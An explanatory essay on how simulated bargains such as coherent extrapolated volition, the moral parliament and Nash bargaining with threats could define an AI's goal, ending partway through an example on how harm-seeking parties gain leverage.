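# Threats and disagreement points in simulated bargains that define an AI's goal

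## How a simulated bargain can define a goal

A simulated bargain is a computed negotiation between models of real people or groups. Someone then uses the result as a goal or as the meaning of an agreement. Most proposals for simulated bargains come from work on advanced artificial intelligence. If an AI became powerful enough to shape the future for everyone, its designers would have to choose its goal, and the people affected want different things. The designers could have the AI work out what those people would agree on, given good information and enough time, and then aim at that. Courts do something similar on a small scale when a contract doesn't cover some event, often asking what the two sides would have agreed to if they had thought of it.

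Negotiations sometimes fail, so any such proposal needs a rule for what happens when the simulated parties cannot agree. This rule can affect the agreement even if it is never used, because it determines how each party would fare without a deal, and a party that would fare well can hold out for more.

### Naming a procedure instead of listing values

A designer can specify an AI's goal directly, by writing down what the AI should value, or indirectly, by naming a procedure and adopting whatever result it gives. The indirect approach is also called indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

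With only one person there is nobody to bargain with, and the definition fits on a line. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on an online reference site that covers AI alignment, starts from the idea of a utility function, a rule that gives every possible world a number according to how good it is. The essay's author does not know what function would describe his or her own preferences, and so defines the utility of a world *w* as

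U(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) turned an idea of this kind into a precise specification. He claimed that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

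The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early case against the simpler approach of writing down good principles for an AI to follow. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he asked readers to picture human values as a sum of a few hundred components. If programmers transferred only ten of them to a machine, it would disregard the rest. It might, for example, keep people from harm by taking away their liberty. Programmers can also be wrong about the ten. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and tell it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Unlike a fixed list of principles, a procedure for working out the goal would leave room for the Greeks' values to change as they learned more.

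There is also a political argument, which matters more for bargaining. In an example from Arbital, two scientists have estimates of the electron's mass that differ by a factor of a million. Each would object to building the other's number into a machine, and a number halfway between would satisfy neither. Both could still accept a machine that weighs evidence by the ordinary rules of probability and reports the result. Similarly, people who disagree about what is good might agree on a method for settling the question, especially before anyone knows what answer it will give.

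The analogy is weaker than it looks because the electron has one mass, while Arbital concedes that Alice and Bob may expect to keep disagreeing however long they reflect. If they do, the method needs a rule for combining their conflicting values, since there is no single answer to find.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's own proposal was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Under CEV, the AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. He uses "extrapolation" to mean working out what a person would want under such conditions. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but wouldn't help him. If Fred had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B.

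Extrapolation gives a person more knowledge, more time to consider arguments and a better understanding of his or her own mind. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred wants to kill Steve and sincerely believes he has a good moral reason. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If Fred understood his motive, he would reject the wish, so Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated volition. Fred's wish disappears because it conflicts with something else he believes, and the definition doesn't guarantee that every wish to harm someone will disappear in this way.

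Once the AI has extrapolated everyone's wishes, it looks for what Yudkowsky called coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people that strong disagreement does not cancel. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to steer the world toward one particular future. Under the proposal as described on Arbital, the AI would leave a matter alone if people's wishes about it did not cohere. For example, if nearly everyone wants not to die but nobody can agree about pizza toppings, it should keep people alive and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate at all, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely, with a shutdown if necessary.

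Leaving things alone works for pizza, since each person can have a different one, but it works less well when two groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. In a discussion below Arbital's entry, one critic points out that many people care about the world at large and not only their own lives, and that such preferences almost necessarily compete. Doing nothing is then one more outcome that suits some people better than others. The critic also doubts that "everyone counts equally" is an obvious starting point, since people could argue for weights based on present influence, or for including the dead or future generations.

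Yudkowsky did not offer a formula for balancing strongly held wishes against widely held ones, and he was uneasy about building compromise into the design from the start. He thought of CEV as an initial procedure whose main job was to find out what procedure humanity would prefer. He worried that a system built on compromise could be almost impossible to switch to another procedure, because the parties would have to compromise about how to stop compromising. The same worry applies to a bargaining rule. Still, an AI that acts on conflicting values needs some way to balance them, and Arbital borrows an idea for this from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

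### The moral parliament

A person may be unsure which moral theory is correct, and the theories may have no common unit for comparing how much is at stake. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom 2009), which reports joint work with the philosopher Toby Ord, suggests that such a person imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain, trade support across issues and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone who assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism would live mostly for their own benefit but might donate part of their income to reducing existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would trade away nearly everything else for that.

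Under ordinary majority voting, the egoist bloc would have no reason to trade. Bostrom and Ord therefore have the delegates act as if a lottery decided the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the delegates do not know this. Newberry and Ord later developed the idea more fully as proportional chances voting in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021).

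The lottery can produce a compromise, as in this example with invented numbers. Spending the whole income selfishly is worth 1 to the egoist delegates and 0 to the utilitarians, donating all of it is worth 0 and 1, and donating 15% is worth 0.95 and 0.15. Without a deal, the egoists expect 0.9 and the utilitarians expect 0.1, so both sides do better by voting for the 15% donation. Newberry and Ord think it is a merit of the scheme that even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a small minority, since the delegates believe that every vote for an option they dislike gives it a real chance of winning.

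The numbers 0.9 and 0.1 come from an assumption about what happens when no deal is possible. Each delegate then votes for its own favourite, and a random draw gives one of them the whole decision. This is a random-dictator baseline. Newberry and Ord reasonably resist the label "random dictator" for their voting method as a whole, because the delegates bargain before they vote and may vote for a compromise, but the label does fit what happens if the bargaining breaks down. In a 2023 note on Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with seeing that this baseline gives far too much power to people who want others harmed for its own sake, and agrees that designers should not start from it.

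### One AI for each person

In 2010 the computer engineer Wei Dai described a scheme in which the bargaining is entirely explicit. The designer creates one AI for each person in a group and gives it that person's utility function. At a set date, a lottery picks one of these AIs and lets it take over the universe. Until then the AIs negotiate, and a supervising process helps them enforce any agreements they make.

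Dai wanted to avoid a difficulty with the standard utilitarian method of averaging everyone's utility functions. Averaging requires a common scale, and it is unclear what would make one unit of Alice's utility equal to one unit of Bob's. The AIs can negotiate without such a scale, because each only has to compare an offer with what its own person would get if there were no agreement. That is an equal chance of each of N worlds, one shaped to each member's taste. Dai expected the AIs to reach an agreement they all preferred to that gamble, in which case it would not matter which of them won the draw.

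One participant in the discussion objected that powerful people would never accept an equal lottery. Dai answered that the weights could be unequal, and that his main point was to use supervised bargaining to combine preferences. Another participant thought it would be better to merge the preferences directly, by some abstract operation on the utility functions, than to have AIs bargain over them. Dai agreed that bargaining was probably not the best way, but defended it as better than any earlier proposal.

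The people in Dai's scheme are the parties to the bargain, and the N AIs are their delegates, the simulated agents that negotiate for them. In Bostrom's parliament, the delegates represent moral theories, and a designer who applies the parliament to CEV replaces the theories with people.

### A treaty term that simulated signatories would settle

A simulated bargain could also define a term in an agreement. Suppose two states that share a river sign a 200-year treaty. The negotiators could not agree on how to divide the water in drought years, so the treaty gives each state a "fair share". If the states ever dispute that phrase, an AI model named in the treaty is to simulate the two delegations that signed it, tell them what has happened to the river since, and let them negotiate. "Fair share" then means whatever split the simulated delegations agree on.

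Nobody has run such a treaty, but there is evidence from a related task. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) masked a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance, and experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time. Large language models were right 88% of the time, but only around 60% when the parties had chosen an unusual term. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that contracting parties include a choice-of-model clause, so that neither side can search for a favourable model after a dispute begins.

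These results concern terms on which two sides had agreed. The river treaty is harder. Its negotiators left the phrase vague because they disagreed, and Arbel and Hoffman accept that a model has no shared preference to recover in such cases. Omri Ben-Shahar's *Bargaining Power Theory Of Default Rules* addresses such gaps. Some missing terms, such as the price, only divide the gains between the parties, and no division is uniquely efficient. A court that wants to copy the bargain the parties would have struck must therefore ask how strong each side's position was. For the river treaty, the model would need to know what each state could expect without a deal.

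### The bargaining problem and the Nash solution

The mathematician John Nash gave the bargaining problem its standard form in 1950. It consists of a set *S* of feasible utilities and a disagreement point *d*. A point in *S* lists each party's utility from some agreement open to them. Because the parties may agree on lotteries between outcomes, *S* is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The disagreement point lists each party's utility if there is no agreement. The parties have something to bargain over if *S* contains a point that is better than *d* for all of them.

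The Nash solution is the point in *S*, at least as good as *d* for everyone, that maximises the product of the parties' gains. For two parties it maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

and for more parties the product has more factors.

Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units of some good, each party values every unit equally, and *d* = (0, 0), so both get nothing if they fail to agree. If one party takes *x* units, the product of their gains is *x*(100 − *x*). A split of 90 and 10 gives 900, a split of 60 and 40 gives 2,400, and an equal split gives the maximum, 2,500. The equal split depends on both parties valuing the good in the same way. If the first party valued its share by the square root of the number of units, so that each extra unit mattered less to it, maximizing the product would give it only a third of the total.

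Nash started from four conditions that a reasonable solution might satisfy, and proved that only the rule of maximising the product meets all of them.

- The parties waste nothing. No other feasible agreement would make one of them better off without making another worse off.
- If *S* and *d* look the same from both sides, both parties gain the same amount.
- The units of utility do not matter. If someone doubles all of one party's utility numbers, or adds a constant to them, the agreement in the real world stays the same.
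- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen changes nothing, as long as the chosen agreement and the disagreement point remain.

The proof for two parties is short. Since units do not matter, we can shift and stretch both utility scales until *d* is (0, 0) and the point in *S* with the largest product is (1, 1). No point in *S* can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because *S* is convex, so a small step from (1, 1) toward such a point would stay in *S* and give a larger product. So *S* fits inside a larger, symmetrical problem that contains every pair of utilities adding up to 2 or less. By the first two conditions, the answer to that larger problem is (1, 1). By the last condition, the answer stays the same when the extra options are removed, so the answer for *S* is also (1, 1), its point with the largest product.

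Because of the condition about units, the Nash solution doesn't require anyone to decide how Alice's utility compares with Bob's, which is also what Dai wanted from his negotiating AIs. Economists have criticized the condition about removed options the most, and some of them think a party's best possible outcome should affect its share even when nobody would choose that outcome. Nash's theorem takes *d* as given and doesn't specify where it comes from.

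### What changes when the bargain is simulated

The disagreement point of a real negotiation is mostly a fact about the world. When a union and an employer fail to agree, for example, there is a strike, and neither side can remove that possibility. In a simulated bargain, the designer chooses the disagreement point. Dai chose an equal lottery over worlds, but could have chosen another outcome, such as a fixed division of resources or a safe shutdown of the whole system.

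The designer also decides what the delegates can do. In the narrowest design, they might only be able to make, accept or refuse offers, without the armies, savings and reputations that real negotiators have. The designer can even edit a delegate's reasons. Arbital describes a version of CEV in which the project's contributors, who are also extrapolated, may veto the result. If any simulated person starts to worry about the veto, the designer deletes the worry so that it cannot influence what that person asks for.

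When a simulated negotiation fails, the AI carries out the failure outcome only because the designer specified that it should. In Bostrom and Ord's parliament, the delegates bargain under a failure rule that nobody will apply. Newberry and Ord note that members of a real parliament would realize this, and reply that one can stipulate the delegates' ignorance. That seems reasonable for imaginary delegates of moral theories, but it is hard to reconcile with extrapolation, since an extrapolated person is meant to know everything the AI knows, which would include the fact that nobody will apply the rule.

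Delegates consider what will happen if they fail to agree, so some may try to make that outcome worse for the others. Describing this precisely requires a baseline, the outcome against which gains, losses and threats are measured. A threat is a commitment to make another party worse off than a stated baseline unless that party concedes something.

Whether an act counts as a threat can depend on the baseline. Suppose that, in the division of 100 units, one delegate commits to refusing any deal that gives it less than 70. If the baseline is (0, 0), this is hard bargaining and not a threat, because a refusal leaves the other party at 0, where it started. If the baseline is an equal split, the same refusal would take the other party from 50 to 0, so the commitment is a threat. A commitment to destroy 20 units that the other party already owns is a threat on either baseline.

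The disagreement point is often the same as the baseline, but it doesn't have to be. The designer may fix *d* in advance, as in the example with (0, 0), or the rules may let each delegate choose what it will do if talks fail and then compute *d* from those choices. A disagreement point set by the parties' threats in this way is called a threat point. The Nash formula then divides the gains measured from that point, so each party chooses its threat to improve its own share.

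## How threats move the disagreement point and divide the gains

The value of a threat depends on how the Nash solution uses the disagreement point, so we begin with a fixed one. Suppose parties A and B can produce a total of V together and that utility is transferable, meaning they can pass it to each other one for one, as two people can with money if each values every dollar equally. If the talks fail, A gets d_A and B gets d_B.

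If A takes *x*, A gains *x* − d_A and B gains V − *x* − d_B. The two gains always add up to V − d_A − d_B, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The Nash solution therefore gives each party its failure payoff plus half of the surplus. A receives

(V + d_A − d_B)/2,

and B receives (V + d_B − d_A)/2.

With V = 100 and *d* = (0, 0), each party gets 50. If failure would instead leave B at −40 and A still at 0, the surplus is 140 and each party gains 70, so A gets 70 and B gets 30. The worse failure outcome reduces B's share by 20 units, even though the bargain doesn't fail.

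Only the difference between the failure payoffs affects the division. With *d* = (−30, −70), A also gets 70 and B gets 30, although A would now suffer too if the talks failed. A gains half a unit by raising its own failure payoff by one or by lowering B's by one, so making failure worse for an opponent helps a party as much as finding a better alternative for itself.

### Nash's model of threats

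Nash's 1950 theory took *d* as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended it to cases where the parties can choose what they will do if talks fail. He considered two people whose interests are neither completely opposed nor identical, and he assumed that they could enforce any agreement they reached. As Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) explain in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, the parties compete before they cooperate:

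1. Each party declares a threat, meaning an action that it will have to take if the talks fail.
2. The two threats together determine what each party would then get, which fixes *d*.
3. The parties choose the best joint plan open to them and divide its gains over *d* by the Nash solution.

In Nash's usage, even a harmless fallback such as walking away counts as a threat. But a party that expects to reach an agreement has no reason to choose a fallback it would like to carry out. Under the division formula, A wants to maximize d_A − d_B and B wants to minimize it. Choosing threats is therefore a zero-sum game, even if the parties have a lot to offer each other.

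John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to such games, so there is a number D such that A has a threat that makes the difference at least D whatever B does, and B has a threat that keeps it to at most D whatever A does. Either party may have to pick its action at random. A gets (V + D)/2 and B gets (V − D)/2.

Kohlberg and Neyman show how this can distinguish two positions that look equal. In the following table, one player chooses a row and the other chooses a column. Each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

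| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

Each player can guarantee itself 0, and the range of possible payoffs is symmetric between them. But the row player decides who comes out ahead, because it finishes one unit ahead in the top row and one unit behind in the bottom row. The column player can only decide whether both do well or both do badly. The row player therefore threatens to play the top row, which makes D equal to 1, and the players divide the best total of 3 into 2 for the row player and 1 for the column player.

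### What a threat is worth

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units from a baseline of (0, 0). Carrying out A's threat would lose B 60 and A 20. Carrying out B's threat would lose each of them 10. If both carry out their threats, A loses 30 in total and B loses 70.

| Who threatens | Disagreement point | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | (0, 0) | 50 | 50 |
| A | (−20, −60) | 70 | 30 |
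| B | (−10, −10) | 50 | 50 |
| Both | (−30, −70) | 70 | 30 |

A's threat moves 20 units from B to A. B's threat would lower both failure payoffs by the same amount, so it gains B nothing, either on its own or as a reply to A's threat.

In general, if A threatens a harm *h* at a cost *c* to itself, d_A falls by *c* and d_B falls by *h*. The difference d_A − d_B grows by *h* − *c*, and A's share grows by half of that:

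A's gain = (*h* − *c*)/2.

B loses the same amount. A threat therefore benefits the threatener if carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatener. The harm to the threatener, *c*, can be negative if it enjoys hurting the target. If B answers with a threat that would do harm *h*′ to A and *c*′ to B, B wins back (*h*′ − *c*′)/2.

We can apply the formula to an example from the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500. In the essay she demands $1,000. Under Nash's model she would get far more, half of $9,500, or $4,750. The essay then gives Bob a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it in reply, carrying out the threat would cost Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000 (assuming he can go into debt), and her gain falls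 to $4,250.

One of the essay's measures of a threat is the ratio of harm to cost, which Bob's button cuts from 20 to 4.4. By that measure Alice's position is much weaker, yet she loses only $500 under the formula. The ratio matters when Bob is unsure whether Alice would press her button, since a costly threat is harder to believe. In Nash's model Bob has no such doubt, because Alice has bound herself to carry out her threat.

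In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, A can choose between an outcome worth 3 to each party and an outcome worth 0 to A and 1 to B. Threatening the worse outcome gains A nothing, because A would lose 3 if it carried out the threat and B would lose only 2. The parties therefore share the total of 6 equally. An older method starts only from what each party could guarantee itself, which is 3 for A and 1 for B, and splits the remaining 2 equally. That gives A 4 and B 2, so A gains from a threat that would hurt A more than B. Kohlberg and Neyman reject the older method for analysing threats partly for this reason.

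We can compare the harm *h* that a threat would do to B with the loss *c* to A from carrying it out by using the rate at which the parties can trade utility, even though rescaling either party's utility doesn't change the Nash solution. Suppose A gains *k* units of utility for each unit B gives up. If we measure V in A's units, A's share becomes (V + d_A − *k*d_B)/2, and making the threat raises that share by (*kh* − *c*)/2. Harm to B counts at the rate at which B can transfer utility to A, so A gains little by threatening someone who has little that A wants, however much the threat would hurt them. In most real problems *k* changes as the parties trade more, so the simple rule is exact only when utility is transferable at a constant rate.

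### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, give the two-party result its cleanest form. They split the payoffs from every outcome into two parts. One part is the average of the two payoffs, on which the parties' interests coincide, and the other is half the difference between them, on which their interests conflict. The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, adds the best available average to the value of the zero-sum game played over the half-differences:

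A's coco value = ½ × (best joint total) + ½ × D.

B's coco value is given by the same formula with a minus sign in place of the plus. The zero-sum game only measures how far each party could outdo the other if it tried, and nobody plays it.

The 2011 version of the paper illustrates this with two hot-dog sellers. Each must choose between the airport, where customers will buy 40 hot dogs, and the beach, where they will buy 100. If both go to the same place, they split the customers. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2, so their profits are as follows, with the first seller's choice on the left.

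| | Second at airport | Second at beach |
|---|---|---|
| First at airport | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| First at beach | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

The sellers earn the most in total, $240, when only the second seller goes to the beach. An equal split would give each $120. In the contest of differences, both go to the beach, where the second seller earns $50 more than the first, so D is −50. The coco value is $95 for the first seller and $145 for the second. To reach these payoffs, the second seller takes the beach and pays the first $55 to stay away.

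This looks like a fair deal, and neither seller has threatened to harm the other. Each earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so both would go there even if they cared only about their own profits and had no hope of a deal. The disagreement point in this example is therefore what would happen anyway, but the coco value does not depend on that.

Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that in richer settings the same rule rewards people for inventing ever nastier ways to hurt each other, even if they never use them. If a party gains an option that it is indifferent to using and that its opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can collect $500, which is (*h* − *c*)/2 with *h* = $1,000 and *c* = 0.

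Switching from the Nash solution to another standard bargaining rule would not help in these cases. Kalai and Kalai show that when two parties have full information and transferable utility, all the major solutions with variable threats, including those of Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, give the same result. Any rule that wastes nothing and treats the parties symmetrically will split the surplus over *d* equally, so each party has the same reason to push *d* in its favour. Rules meant to avoid this result have to change something else, such as which threats can affect *d*.

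Kalai and Kalai also derive the coco value from a list of conditions, five when the parties have full information. The parties waste nothing. Adding a constant to one party's payoffs adds the same constant to its value. Taking away one of a party's actions cannot make that party better off. If one party's payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome, its value is at least as high as the other's. Finally, removing an action that duplicates others does not change either party's value.

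To prove this, we add a constant to each party's payoffs so that the coco value becomes (0, 0), and suppose some other value satisfies the conditions. We then give B an extra action that leaves both parties at 0 whatever A does. The extra option cannot hurt B, and the best total is still 0, so A's value cannot have risen. Removing all of A's actions except its best threat cannot raise A's value either. In the game that remains, A always gets at least as much as B, so A's value is at least as high as B's. The two values add up to 0, so A's is at least 0, and it was no lower in the original game. The same argument applies to B, so both get exactly 0. The proof relies heavily on the condition about removing actions, which also guarantees that a party never loses by acquiring a new way to hurt someone.

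### More than two parties

A simulated bargain over humanity's future would have billions of parties, and they could threaten each other in groups. John Harsanyi extended Nash's model by letting every possible coalition play against everyone outside it. For a coalition S, let D(S) be the value of the zero-sum game in which the members of S try to maximise their total payoff minus everyone else's. When S contains all *n* parties, D(S) is the best total they can achieve.

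Kohlberg and Neyman use D(S) in a formula for each party's share. The share is the average of *n* numbers, one for each coalition size from 1 to *n*. Each number is the average of D(S) over the coalitions of that size that include the party. With two parties, the formula again gives the coco value. Kohlberg and Neyman prove that only this formula satisfies a short list of conditions. The most distinctive condition is that everyone receives the same amount if no coalition can come out ahead of the parties outside it.

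In one of their examples, four parties get 1 each if the first of them approves a project, and nothing otherwise. Alone, the first party does best by refusing, which leaves everyone with 0. With one partner, the best it can do is tie with the other two. With two partners, it can approve, which gives its side 3 and the remaining party 1, a difference of 2. All four together get 4. The first party's share is the average of 0, 0, 2 and 4, which is 1.5, and the other three split the remaining 2.5 equally, getting 5/6 each.

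With only two parties, the power to refuse would have no value, because a refusal would hurt the approver as much as its opponent. With four parties, the same refusal hurts three others. As the number of parties grows, the approver's share approaches a quarter of everything the group produces.

In large groups, the regulators' share depends heavily on the approval rule. Kohlberg and Neyman find that two regulators together receive about 42% of the output if the project needs approval from both, but about 8.5% if it needs approval from only one, since the other parties can play one regulator off against the other. Penalties for unjustified refusals also reduce a regulator's share. If the regulator loses a fraction *c* of the output its refusal destroys, the value of its position is multiplied by (1 − *c*)². A penalty equal to half the lost output would cut a single regulator's share from 25%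 to about 6%.

These results apply to any simulated bargain that gives a few delegates a veto. They also suggest why Arbital's version of CEV deletes simulated people's worries about the contributors' veto. If those people could take the veto into account, the contributors could use it to claim a larger share.

The formula assumes that every coalition holds together perfectly and faces a united opposition, which is a strong assumption for large groups. It is also impractical to compute directly for many parties, since 30 can form over a billion coalitions.

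Some economists use "threat" in a milder sense. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, consider groups that can leave and live on what they produce by themselves. A group blocks a proposed agreement if all its members would do better by leaving. Ray and Vohra show that, under conditions close to Nash's own, the parties consider only the agreements that no group would block and choose the one that maximises the product of their gains over *d*. The option to leave therefore limits the possible agreements but does not change *d*.

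Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units and A could get 40 by leaving. If the 40 is included in the disagreement point *d*, A gets 70. If it acts only as a limit, each gets 50, because A can't credibly threaten to give up 50 for 40. With an outside option of 60, A gets 80 if the option is included in *d* and 60 if it acts as a limit. Ray and Vohra cite experiments and a strategic analysis by Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton that favour treating such options as limits.

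Groups can still affect the outcome under this approach. Suppose three parties are dividing 120 units, and any two could leave and produce 90. An equal split of 40 won't hold, because two parties could leave and take 45 each. At least two parties must get 45 to keep every pair from leaving, so the result is 45, 45 and 30. The theory doesn't determine who gets the 30. Harsanyi's version gives each party 40, because all three are in identical positions.

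Ray and Vohra's threats involve no harm to outsiders. If we applied their approach to A's threat to give up 20 in order to make B lose 60, the threat would gain A nothing, because carrying it out would leave A at −20 and A would never turn down a reasonable agreement for that. So a willingness to harm others benefits a party only if the bargaining rule lets it change the disagreement point. In a simulated bargain, the designer decides whether the rule allows this.

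### Why the parties need not carry out their threats

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash assumed that each side fully knows the other's preferences. Under that assumption, both can work out the same *d* and the same solution. Since the solution is better for both than *d*, they agree on it, and nobody has to carry out a threat. The threats still affect the outcome, because the solution depends on *d*. This is also why A can gain from a threat that would lose it 20 if carried out.

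In practice, an opponent may doubt that A would carry out its threat, because doing so after talks have failed would hurt A and gain it nothing. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, argued that this makes threats inherently implausible, and that the threatener's problem is to make them plausible enough. This problem doesn't arise in Nash's model, which assumes that each party must do what it declared. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts.

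If the delegates' threats determine *d* in a simulated bargain, the program automatically binds every delegate to its threat. Real people often escape threats because the threatener cannot prove that they are serious, and this kind of simulation would remove that protection.

Nash's model also lets a party bind itself to a threat but doesn't let its opponent bind itself to ignore threats, because the Nash solution applies whatever *d* turns out to be. Diffractor makes the related complaint that a party picks a fallback that hurts its opponent only because it knows the opponent will settle, and would regret that choice if talks failed. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious winner when both sides predict each other perfectly. The threatener might give up because it foresees a refusal, or the target might give in because it foresees that the threatener will follow through.

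### How real harm returns

Even well-informed parties may fail to agree by mistake. Suppose that talks fail with probability *p*, whatever the threats are, and that otherwise the parties divide the total as before. A's threat now gains it (*h* − *c*)/2 with probability 1 − *p* and costs it *c* with probability *p*. The threat is still worth making as long as

*p* < (*h* − *c*)/(*h* + *c*).

If carrying out the threat lowers B's payoff by 60 and A's by 20, A would threaten whenever fewer than half of negotiations fail. At a failure rate of 5%, the threat raises A's average payoff by 18 and lowers B's by 22. Their combined average payoff falls by 4 because there is a 5% chance that the threat is carried out and destroys 80.

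Threats can leave two evenly matched parties both worse off. If each can make the other lose 60 units by losing 20 itself, and both threaten to do so, they still split the 100 units equally, but the disagreement point is now (−80, −80). If bargaining fails 5% of the time, each gets 43.5 on average, compared with 47.5 if neither had threatened. But a party that gives up its threat while still facing the other's would get only 25.5, so both keep threatening, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

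Private information can lead to harm even when neither side makes a mistake. Suppose A has bound itself to carry out a threat unless B pays. Carrying it out would cost A 20. B knows how much the threat would hurt it, but A knows only that there is an 80% chance the harm would be 60 and a 20% chance it would be 10. If A demands slightly less than 10, B always pays. If A demands slightly less than 60, B pays four times out of five, and A averages about 44 after subtracting the cost of carrying out the threat the rest of the time. A rational A therefore makes the larger demand and harms B one time in five.

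Kalai and Kalai extend the coco value to some cases of private information, but only where the parties can check the information afterwards. This includes a weather forecast but not how much someone enjoys owning a work of art. They cite a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showing that it can be impossible to guarantee the best joint outcome when the parties have private information.

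In principle, a simulated bargain could avoid this by letting the delegates read each other's utility functions. An error in the models would then distort the division of the gains but would not make the talks fail. But a designer may have reasons to limit what the delegates know. In the river treaty, for example, realistic delegations would keep secrets from each other, as the real ones did.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* also describes a "threat auction", in which several parties threaten the same target and try to outbid each other. The target cannot give in to all of them, so some are more likely to carry out their threats. The essay tentatively suggests that such auctions would not work well for the threateners, since a target facing many demands has more reason to refuse them all.

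*Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option* (Heinicke, Mill and Orzen, 2024) reports an experiment on how people bargain when one of them can do great harm. Pairs bargained over how to divide 100 tokens, making proposals in real time with no other communication. In some pairs, one person had a "nuclear option" and could devastate the other's payoff if the negotiation failed, at a heavy cost to their own. Each pair met only once, so a purely selfish player would never have used the option.

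People without the nuclear option earned considerably less than in ordinary bargaining, but those who had it did not generally earn more. Some of them used it, which hurt both sides. The option also led to more agreements, but mainly where the two people together would have earned more by not agreeing. Those who had it did gain from activating it against especially tough opponents, who then became more willing to compromise.

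The experiment suggests that (*h* − *c*)/2 poorly predicts what threateners earn when commitment is imperfect. Much of what the targets lost because of the threat did not go to the threateners. The experiment does not test Nash's model directly, because nobody could commit to a threat in advance.

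## Why parties that want others harmed gain power

The parties discussed so far threaten harm as a tactic, and carrying out a threat usually leaves them worse off. A harm-seeking party wants others harmed as an end in itself, so it doesn't need to bluff or commit in advance to carrying out its threats. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* describes how an agent that values the frustration of its opponent's wishes finds a destructive fight less bad and a victory more rewarding.

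A party that wants others harmed can gain power even in a simulated bargain where nobody makes a threat. The clearest case is the parliamentary version of CEV, in which delegates for extrapolated people bargain under rules that Bostrom and Ord devised for moral theories. Arbital favours the parliament partly because a small group can prevail on something it cares about deeply. Vegans, for example, could protect animals without seizing control of the AI, because they would strongly oppose hurting animals and most people would gain little from it. Thomas Cederborg, who studies what would happen if an AI successfully pursued a proposed goal, found that the same feature gives an advantage to people who want to hurt others.

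### What the delegates believe

Bostrom's delegates expect a lottery to decide the outcome, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Under the random-dictator baseline, a group with 1% of the delegates therefore expects a 1% chance of getting exactly the future it wants if nobody makes a deal.

The group's real chance of winning is usually zero, because any option that most of the other 99% supported would win easily. The group could win only if everyone else split their votes very finely, for example evenly among 100 or more options. The other delegates therefore make concessions to avoid a danger that exists mainly in their beliefs, and the AI actually carries out those concessions.

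A party can gain influence by favouring an option that is terrible for others, because they will make concessions to avoid it. In an example from Newberry and Ord, a woman is choosing her dinner and 40% of the delegates prefer pork pie, and the rest have a reason to offer them something else. Newberry and Ord also argue that a moral theory cannot gain influence just by treating more decisions as important, since its number of delegates depends only on its probability, but this limit does not stop a party from winning concessions by favouring what others want to avoid.

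### Fanatics and heretics

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) imagines a tiny group of fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and believe that heretics should suffer as much as possible. He assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so the problem does not come from errors in extrapolation. The delegates hold a single vote on what kind of AI should take over.

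Delegates on both sides believe that each vote for an option gives it some chance of happening, so without a deal, the fanatics' delegates vote for the maximum punishment. But both sides prefer a large chance of a lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum one. Most delegates from each side therefore vote for the lesser punishment, which then also wins under the real voting rule.

The lesser punishment can still be appalling. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them to matter as much as possible to that heretic, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The heretics' delegates would accept this if the AI could think of something far worse.

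Some invented numbers show how. Suppose fanatics are 1% of the population and the outcomes have the following values.

| Outcome | Value to a fanatic | Value to a heretic |
|---|---|---|
| Heretics' favourite future | 0 | 1 |
| Lesser punishment | 0.02 | −1,000 |
| Maximum punishment | 1 | −1,000,000 |

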